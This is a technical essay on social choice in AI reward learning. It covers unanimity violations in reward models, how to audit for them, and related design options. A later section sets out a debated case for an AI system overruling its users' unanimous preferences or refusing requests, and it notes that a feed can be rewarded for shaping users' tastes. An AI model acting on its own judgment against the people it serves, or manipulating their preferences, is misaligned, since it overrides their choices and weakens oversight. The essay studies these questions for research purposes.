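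Their improved version therefore adds a penalty whenever the linear part fails to put a winner ahead by the margin. This version reversed 0.44% of unanimous pairs. Ideally the penalty would count reversed pairs, but that problem is hard to solve exactly, so the program adds up the sizes of the shortfalls instead. The program took 722 seconds on the 500 elections. The Bradley-Terry reward took 2,979 seconds, but with a general-purpose solver that developers would be unlikely to use for this task.

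Neither version can guarantee that the linear part respects unanimity. When the majorities don't form a cycle, the program uses only the majority winners, so it treats a five-to-nothing result the same as a three-to-two result. A theorem by Ge and colleagues about linear rules that use only majority winners implies that the linear part reverses a unanimous preference for some groups of voters. A larger penalty for unanimous pairs would be a natural improvement, but the researchers didn't test one.

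### Comparisons in every direction, all of the same length

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training method and change the data. They represent each comparison as the difference between the two responses' features. The direction of this difference determines which response a voter with linear preferences favours, and its length affects how much the comparison influences the loss.

Their Theorem 4 assumes an ideal dataset in which comparisons cover all directions evenly, have equal lengths, and include every voter's choice. It also assumes that the loss is convex, differentiable, never decreasing, bounded below and rising at zero, as the Bradley-Terry loss is, and that at least two voters have weights that point in different directions. Under these assumptions, the best linear reward satisfies PO, even for pairs that nobody compared.

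The proof runs as follows:

1. Because the data look the same from every direction, a voter's loss depends only on the length of the reward's weight vector and on its angle to the voter's own weights. If the length stays fixed, turning the reward towards a voter lowers that voter's loss.
2. Suppose the best reward reversed a change x that every voter likes. Adding some of x to the reward's weights, and adjusting them to keep their length the same, would turn the reward towards every voter at once.
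3. Every voter's loss would fall, so the original reward could not have been the best.

Comparisons spread evenly across directions can still produce a reversal if their lengths vary. Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample with two features, in which comparisons that differ mainly in the second feature are slightly longer than the others. Two groups of voters are almost equal in size and have almost opposite preferences. The larger group has weights (1, 1), and the two groups agree only on changes close to (−1, 1), which lower the first feature and raise the second by about the same amount.

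The longer comparisons produce larger gradients on the second weight, which tends to raise it, but they also let a smaller weight produce the same gap in scores, which tends to lower it. The second effect is stronger, so if comparisons along the second feature are 10% longer, the trained weights are roughly proportional to (0.97, 0.93). The reward therefore falls for changes close to (−1, 1), although both groups favour them. The violation is mild because the groups are nearly indifferent to those changes.

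Lengths may still vary if they are independent of the direction and the voter. A developer can also make them equal by dividing each feature difference by its length before calculating the loss. This doesn't change which response any linear voter prefers. In the six-response example, dividing by length removes the reversal. The weights change from about (0.42, 0.09) to about (0.27, 1.14), and the reward reproduces the majority's full ranking, with c′ about 0.03 above c. The short comparison between c′ and c now influences the weights as much as the long ones do. The directions in this example are far from even, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and the same adjustment may fail elsewhere.

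Covering all directions evenly is much harder. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to identify neglected directions, and then giving comparisons in the neglected directions more weight or collecting more of them. Reweighting can't help in directions with no comparisons, and with hundreds of features most directions will have few. How many comparisons a developer would need is an open question.

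The ideal dataset does not ensure PMC, and Theorem 5 of the same paper proves that the best reward can still violate it. (A later paper by Dong, Yu and Poupart, described next, summarises this work as showing that reweighting can enforce both properties, which overstates it.)

### Free scores and finer features

As described earlier, training on the majority's choice for each pair makes an unrestricted reward follow the Copeland rule. Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, built the majority's choice into the loss, and according to Nasipuri and colleagues the resulting reward satisfies both PO and PMC. The theorem about linear rules doesn't apply because the scores are unrestricted. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, report that Xiao and colleagues also found that RLHF satisfies PMC when a single person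 labels each comparison. Many preference datasets have only one label per comparison, but they can't be used to identify unanimous preferences.

If linear scores are too restrictive, a developer might try richer features, but Dong and colleagues show that this has a drawback. They split a reward's excess loss, meaning its loss beyond the lowest that any prediction could achieve, into two parts. One part comes from features that fail to distinguish between responses when people prefer one to the other. The other comes from combined preferences that no single score can represent.

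In an example from Dong and colleagues, two thirds of people prefer response 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. If the features can't tell 1 from 3, the reward must score them equally, even though two thirds prefer 3. If the features distinguish all three, an exact fit would need 1 to outscore 2, 2 to outscore 3, and 3 to outscore 1, each by ln 2, which is impossible. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on each of these two sources of loss. As the features become finer, the first bound falls and the second rises. In experiments on three real datasets (Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench), total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

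This trade-off concerns majorities and vote shares, and it doesn't justify reversing a unanimous preference. Each person's ranking contains all the unanimous preferences, so those preferences can never form a cycle. When Nasipuri and colleagues added features while keeping the number of elections fixed, the Bradley-Terry reward reversed a smaller share of unanimous pairs in every case. The share fell from 14.93% with 25 features to 5.70% with 100 in one comparison, and from 8.34% with 150 to 2.24% with 768 in another.

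### Maximal lotteries never use a unanimously rejected response

Another approach, *Nash learning from human feedback* (Munos et al., 2024), replaces scores with a model that predicts how likely people are to prefer one response to another. The goal of training is a policy (a set of probabilities over responses) that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Hollender and Kraiczy note that such a policy is a *maximal lottery*, which Peter Fishburn described in 1984.

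A maximal lottery gives zero probability to a response x if everyone prefers another available response y.

1. Make a new lottery by moving all of that probability from x to y, and compare it with the old one.
2. Against any third response, y wins at least as often as x does, as in the argument about the Borda count.
3. Against x itself, y always wins, while x would only tie. The old lottery produces x with probability q, so the move gives the new lottery a strict advantage.
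4. The new lottery therefore wins more than half of its comparisons with the old one (at least 1/2 + q²/2 of them, counting a tie as half a win). This contradicts the assumption that the old lottery was maximal.

For the three neighbours who elected plan d by voting in stages, the maximal lottery gives plans a, b and c a one-third chance each and gives d none. A lottery that gave all four plans a one-quarter chance each would lose 56.25% of the time to one that moved d's share to c.

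The guarantee holds only if the predicted preferences are accurate. If the preference model wrongly predicts that x does better than y against some third response, x may get some probability. Nash learning's objective also normally includes a penalty for departing from the starting model (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025, *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*). As in ordinary RLHF, the penalty leaves some probability on any response that the starting model might give. In the earlier example, where the starting model gives x 99% of the time, x remains more likely than the unanimously preferred y unless the penalty's weight is below about 0.11.

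A maximal lottery also has to choose at random when no response has majority support against all the others. Pásztor and colleagues consider this undesirable when users need consistent answers. They propose training two policies, a Leader that gives a response and a Follower that sees it and tries to give one that people prefer. Without penalties, the Leader can play optimally without randomness by giving the response that does best against its strongest rival.

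The Leader would never choose a response that everyone ranks below another, because it would get no support against that other response. The Follower, however, could violate unanimity when two responses tie. If the Leader picks plan a, plans c and d each beat it by two votes to one, so the Follower could choose d even though all three neighbours prefer c. Breaking ties by comparing the tied responses with each other would prevent this.

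### Auditing a reward model on unanimous pairs

A developer can test for reversals without knowing how the model was trained. The test requires several judgements of each pair and access to the model's scores.

1. **Collect new comparisons.** Use prompts that played no part in training, and have the same panel of people judge every pair separately. If the reward is meant to combine written principles, record a judgement under each principle. Include pairs of responses from the trained language model as well as from the starting model, because training may favour responses unlike those in the original data.
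2. **Confirm that the agreement is real.** Five people who choose at random will all agree on one pair in 16, and ten people on one in 512. Ask a second panel to judge the pairs that appear unanimous, or at least those that the reward reverses, along with a random sample of the others for comparison.
3. **Score the pairs with the deployed model.** Leave out any corrections, such as slacks, that new responses won't have. Count reversals and ties separately, and also report the error rate on pairs with a divided majority. A reward that ignored the responses' quality would reverse about half of the unanimous pairs.
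4. **Report the uncertainty.** If the model reverses none of 300 independent unanimous pairs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Repeat the audit with reward models trained from different random seeds if the developer has them.
5. **Look for patterns.** Sort the pairs by the length and direction of their feature differences. The theorems suggest that short differences and uncommon directions carry the greatest risk, so a low average could hide a high rate in one of these groups.
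6. **Estimate the effect on the language model.** With a penalty weight w, a reversed gap of g multiplies the odds of the worse response against the better one by e^(g/w), so even a small gap matters when w is small.
7. **Find the cause.** For a linear reward, use a linear program to look for weights that put every unanimous winner at least one point ahead. If such weights exist, the features are adequate and the fault lies in the loss or the data, so try equal lengths, reweighting or extra penalties for unanimous pairs. If none exist, some of the feature differences, each multiplied by a positive number, add up to zero, and the linear program can identify them. No linear reward can then respect all of those preferences, so the developer needs better features.

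After any repair, the developer should repeat the audit on fresh pairs, since a model can learn the old ones without improving on others.

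## What respecting unanimity does and does not do for the people an AI serves

A developer who has removed every reversal from a reward model can truthfully claim that the model never goes against a preference all its components share. How much this helps users depends on whom the components represent and how often they agree.

### Whose agreement counts

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a system in which reward models, each imitating one person, vote in place of people. A "jury" of these models ranks several candidate responses, and a voting rule picks the one that users see. To limit the resources the models need, all the jurors share a small set of learned scoring functions and differ only in how they weight them.

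Suppose the jurors share one function that measures accuracy and another that measures politeness, but none that measures privacy. Response y is slightly more accurate than x and just as polite, but it includes a neighbour's home address. Every juror with a positive weight on accuracy ranks y above x, even if all the people the jurors represent would prefer x. A voting rule that respects the jurors' unanimity must then rank y above x, against the people's unanimous preference.

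A jury's unanimous choice also depends on who is on it. Freedman tested the system on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, each with weights on six moral concerns. The average weight on equality was negative for both sixteenth-century groups (−1.0 for traditionalists and −0.3 for reformists) and 1.2 for twenty-first-century progressives. If two responses differed only in how far they promoted equality, typical sixteenth-century jurors would unanimously reject the one that typical modern progressives would unanimously choose. Real panels of raters also come from a particular time and place.

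People outside the component set have no say. Suppose an AI system sets prices for two competing shops and serves only their owners. Each shop buys an item for 8 and sells 100 of them at 10, for a profit of 200. If both charged 12, each would sell 80 and make 320. Both owners prefer the higher price, so an objective built from their profits must rank it higher to respect unanimity. Together the owners gain 240, but customers pay 320 more for the 160 items they still buy, and some go without.

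Including the customers as components would remove the unanimity. In general, adding people to the set can eliminate unanimous preferences but never create them, so a developer who includes everyone affected protects more people, but on fewer questions.

Developers usually know the views of only a sample, and Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalise from its annotators to a wider population of users. If 30% of users prefer x to y and the rest prefer y, a random panel of five will still unanimously prefer y about 17% of the time.

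### How seldom everyone agrees

Suppose each rater independently takes the popular side of a pair with probability 0.9. Five raters then all take that side about 59% of the time, and fifty do so about 0.5% of the time. For fifty raters to agree on half of all pairs, each would need to take the popular side about 98.6% of the time.

In the Habermas Machine data, all five people agreed on about a quarter of the pairs, which gives a rough idea of how often real people agree. Five independent raters who each took the popular side 76% of the time would agree about that often, and fifty would agree on about one pair in a million. The true figure for fifty people is probably much higher, because agreement varies between pairs. For example, almost everyone prefers a correct sum to an incorrect one.

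Careless answers also hide agreement. If fifty people all prefer y but each answers wrongly 2% of the time, their recorded answers will be unanimous only 36% of the time.

A developer could require the reward to respect any preference that 90% of people share, not only unanimous ones. But such preferences can contradict one another. With ten people and ten responses, each response can beat the next by nine votes to one while the last beats the first by the same margin, so no ranking respects all ten of these preferences. The same contradiction can arise at any threshold below 100% if there are enough people and responses.

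Halpern and colleagues accept that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice, but they think it is worth studying because a method that violates unanimity can go against the strongest possible sign of consensus, which every standard voting rule follows. On this view, unanimity is useful mainly as a test for defects in a method.

### How little the guarantee secures

An AI can respect unanimity and still give one user all the weight, or impose a large loss on one user for small gains to the rest. Suppose 99 users each prefer x to y by 1 unit, while the remaining user is 200 units worse off with x. Choosing x over y lowers the total by 101 units, but neither choice overrules a unanimous preference.

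Some definitions of unanimity require even less. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, call a procedure unanimous if it does what is best for the participants whenever they all have identical preferences. A *random dictatorship*, which picks one participant at random and does what that person wants, meets this definition. They prove that the total welfare it produces can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best attainable, although the loss was limited in the four real datasets they examined.

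A random dictatorship can also leave everyone worse off than another available policy. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree on two questions. Ana values getting her way, rather than tossing a coin, at 5 on the first question and 0.5 on the second. Ben's values are reversed. Under a random dictatorship, each is equally likely to win both questions or lose both, so on average neither does better than with coin tosses. If Ana decided the first question and Ben the second, each would gain 5 − 0.5 = 4.5.

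This matters for deployed systems because Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF can have the same expected effect as a random dictatorship. Their result assumes linear utilities, raters who answer without noise, the same mix of raters on every question, training questions that match those in use, and a model that chooses between answers with the probabilities its reward predicts. Under these assumptions, a system trained on Ana's and Ben's answers would toss a coin on each question, although Ana and Ben would both prefer the trade. An audit of unanimous pairs would find nothing wrong, because they disagree on both questions.

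A cautious designer might go further and make only changes that nobody opposes. Unlike the Pareto principle, this rule also applies when people disagree. It gives everyone a veto and so protects the existing arrangement. If Ana has nine of ten coins and Ben has one, every other division takes a coin from somebody, so nothing changes. An update that stopped a chatbot from writing scam emails would also fail, because scammers would object. People could even block changes they like to demand something in return.

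### The argument for sometimes overruling everyone

The case for overruling a unanimous preference has four premises:

1. A shared preference matters because satisfying it usually serves people's interests or respects their choices.
2. Sometimes satisfying it does neither of these things, or does so at the expense of outsiders.
3. The system, or the people who write its rules, can recognise such cases.
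4. Overruling people works better than the alternatives, such as giving them more information.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) defend a version of the starting premise, arguing that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what matters rather than the thing that matters. Training data often don't record personal wishes. A rater who marks one response as more helpful is judging its helpfulness, and may not want it for herself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that Harsanyi's theorem most naturally applies to preferences about people's own welfare, so it doesn't directly support agreement among raters' judgements, though it seems to.

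People are entitled to make choices that don't serve their interests. If Ana and Ben both want an ugly garden, the landlord's taste is not a good enough reason to refuse. The dispute is therefore about cases in which neither people's interests nor their right to choose seems to support following their agreement.

### Agreement based on a mistake

Five raters may all prefer a confident answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine. They want accurate advice, so following their preference would not give them what they want. One proposal is that a system should satisfy the preferences people would have if they were better informed, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a partial solution.

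Agreement among raters is usually evidence that they are right. Suppose x and y are equally likely to be the better answer, and each rater independently identifies it 70% of the time. When all five agree, they are right 98.6% of the time, so a system needs very strong evidence to justify overruling them. But if they all relied on the same misleading cue, their five opinions are no stronger evidence than one, and the figure falls to 70%.

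The system can usually also give people the missing information and ask again. If they still prefer the same answer, it is harder to call their preference a mistake. This may not work as well for spurious unanimity, since the duellists may both stay overconfident. Developers can do the same during training by showing raters a fact-check and collecting new labels. A mistaken preference is therefore more often a reason to inform people than to overrule them.

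### Malice

Harsanyi's theorem is the main argument for adding up people's utilities, but in a 1977 essay he excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice from the sum. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt somebody else out of spite.

Excluding spiteful preferences can conflict with unanimity even when nobody else is affected. Suppose Ana's utility is her own payoff minus 1.5 times Ben's, and Ben's is his own payoff minus 1.5 times Ana's. Payoffs of 5 each give both a utility of −2.5, and payoffs of 1 each give both −0.5, so both prefer the lower payoffs. A planner who ignores the spite chooses 5 each and overrules them. Harsanyi's reason for the exclusion supports the planner's choice, since goodwill towards either person is no reason to help them hurt the other.

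Such cases require people to care more about hurting each other than about their own payoffs. Two people who dislike an outsider need much less spite to agree to hurt that person, provided they lose nothing by it.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) estimates that a third of the people in its data put a negative weight on another person's payoff. The typical person put a positive weight on it, about a ninth of the weight on their own. The study attributes the difference from earlier work to its more flexible formula, but such a formula can also make random variation look like spite. If the estimate is right, five people chosen independently would all have negative weights about 0.4% of the time, so a group that shares a grudge is a greater concern than a random panel.

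The main objection to excluding malice is that someone has to identify it. Fraud victims who want the culprit punished may be seeking justice or revenge, and their choices alone won't show which. The same problem arose with the meddlesome preferences in Sen's paradox.

### Preferences that the system has shaped

Suppose every user of a news feed initially rates a varied feed at 5 and one full of outrage at 3. After several months of the outrage feed, every user rates it at 6 and the varied feed at 2, so their unanimous preference has reversed. If the developer trains the system on ratings collected later, the outrage feed earns 6 while the varied feed would have earned 5, so training rewards the system for changing users' tastes.

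The final agreement is poor evidence that outrage serves these people, because the system produced that agreement. But all tastes have causes, and someone who learns to love jazz from a recommendation has not obviously been wronged. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want systems to let people's values grow without manipulating them, and they acknowledge that nobody has a clear test for telling growth from manipulation.

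A developer could judge the feed by the preferences people had before using it, but this would hold them to their old tastes. Freedman calls the large-scale version of this problem *value lock-in*, and proposes periodically collecting comparisons from new participants and adding models of them to the jury. That helps when values change for reasons unrelated to the system, but if the system has already shaped the new participants' tastes, updating the jury strengthens the system's influence. Comparing them with people who have never used the system would at least show how their tastes differ.

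### Harm to outsiders

The case for overruling a unanimous preference is strongest in the price-setting example, because the owners' agreement was not evidence of what was good for their customers. Refusing to raise the price is also not paternalistic, since it protects the customers rather than the owners. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant might try to dissuade a user who wishes someone harm out of anger, and might refuse a request to harm someone directly.

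But almost every action affects outsiders in some way, and a ban on any harm would bring back the universal veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the people affected should negotiate standards for each kind of AI system. In one of their examples, most users would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders might have a veto. This veto is narrower than the universal one because it covers only uses of the holder's own work.

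Critics may say that the parties will never agree on such standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two answers. People can agree on a standard more easily than on a complete ranking of outcomes, and developers could sometimes use standards that people *would* accept. The second answer is weaker because it replaces an agreement with the developer's guess.

Negotiated standards provide a further reason to overrule people. Suppose everyone accepts a rule that a medical assistant never releases records without written consent. In a particular case, everyone involved might prefer to skip the paperwork. Following the rule overrules them, but it keeps the assistant predictable, which is why they accepted the rule.

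### Can the system recognise these cases?

Even a fairly accurate system would often overrule people wrongly. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 unanimous preferences deserve overruling, and the system detects 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will overrule 18 preferences correctly and 49 incorrectly, so 73% of its interventions will be mistakes.

Intervening is then worthwhile only if it prevents at least 2.7 times as much harm in a justified case as it causes in a mistaken one. Preventing serious injury to an outsider may well meet this standard, but preventing an unwise choice of garden won't. When a decision can wait, the system can refer the flagged preference to a person instead of overruling it.

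### What different designs protect

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes how designers who train a voting rule can use conditions such as Pareto efficiency as limits on what the rule may do, as one goal among several, or as tests of the finished rule. Other proposals train separate policies for different groups or limit each person's losses.

| Design | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
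|---|---|---|
| Unanimity as a hard constraint | Every preference that the components share, on the pairs it covers | Outsiders, and people whose shared preference is mistaken |
| Unanimity as an audit | Users, if someone acts on the findings | Users until someone finds and fixes the fault |
| Unanimity as one value among several | Shared preferences, unless another value outweighs them | People whose agreement loses the trade-off |
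| Separate policies | Groups with different tastes in private matters | People affected by another group's policy |
| Limits on individual harm | Each person the limits cover, including dissenters | Anyone not covered, and people who would gain from a change that the limits block |

A hard unanimity constraint suits cases where the components represent the people affected and those people understand the options. It also enforces unanimous preferences that are mistaken, so a designer who wants exceptions should write them down before training. For example, the constraint might not apply to responses that endanger a third party.

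Treating unanimity as one value among several lets designers allow exceptions without listing them. If the penalty for reversing a unanimous pair is 2 points, training will favor the reversal whenever it improves the other terms by more than 2. But the penalty is the same whether the reversal protects an outsider or merely makes answers sound more fluent. An and Du warn that such soft constraints can fail silently, so this design needs an audit as well.

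A model that accurately predicts a voting rule's outcomes still needs to be audited for whether it follows the rule's principles. An and Du describe experiments by Hornischer and Terzopoulou, who trained neural networks to imitate established voting rules. The networks were accurate but often violated the rules' defining principles on unfamiliar data. Adding training examples that illustrated a principle did not automatically fix this, but optimising directly for the principles produced new rules that made different trade-offs between them.

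### Separate policies for separate groups

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, train a set of policies for groups with different preferences, without knowing who belongs to which group. Their method treats each recorded comparison as a component:

1. Start with a random collection of candidate policies.
2. Put the comparisons in random order. Keep only the candidates that get the first comparison right, then filter these by the next one, and so on. If every remaining candidate gets a comparison wrong, keep them all.
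3. Repeat with new random orders to select more candidates, make small random changes to them, and return to step 2.

When two groups give contradictory answers, the comparison that comes first in the order prevails, so different orders favour different groups and the final set can contain a policy for each. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues argue that, if the comparisons contain no errors, each group's best policy is Pareto optimal for the pooled comparisons. The Pareto-optimal policies are therefore a sensible place to look for one that suits each group.

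Personalisation works well for private matters, such as whether a robot hands over an object to someone's left or right, but it can't settle a question that needs a single answer for everyone, such as a public price. Halpern and colleagues also warn that it can narrow what people see and reinforce their existing views. They mention that sampling at random from the set of policies maintains variety. But in a shared decision, random sampling has the same fault as random dictatorship, since Ana and Ben would both rather trade.

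### Limits on harm to any individual

Wojtowicz and colleagues set a *floor* under each person's utility and maximise a weighted sum of utilities subject to the floors. They prove that the solution also maximises a weighted sum without floors, in which people whose floors are binding receive extra weight. If all the original weights are positive, so are the new ones, and the solution is Pareto efficient. Protecting individuals this way therefore never requires the system to choose one policy when everyone prefers another.

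Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors on preferences over chatbot responses from 2,387 people. The utilitarian optimum, RLHF and a random dictatorship each left some people worse off than a model that chose between responses at random. Floors removed these losses, but higher floors reduced average welfare more, and a small number of people accounted for the decline. The calculation assumes that the developer knows which questions users will ask and that utilities are linear in 15 features, though the researchers don't claim that 15 are enough in practice.

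The strictest floor guarantees that nobody does worse than under random choice. If one person's preferences are exactly opposite to everyone else's, the system can then do no better than random choice for anyone, which is the universal veto again. A looser floor might let each person lose up to 10% of the most they could have gained, but in the same case the others would get at most 10% of their own maximum gain.

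Setting a floor therefore requires a judgement about how much a dissenter may lose for other people's benefit. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that whoever sets the floors holds considerable power, and they leave open who that should be. Outsiders, such as the shops' customers, get no protection unless the designer gives them floors too.
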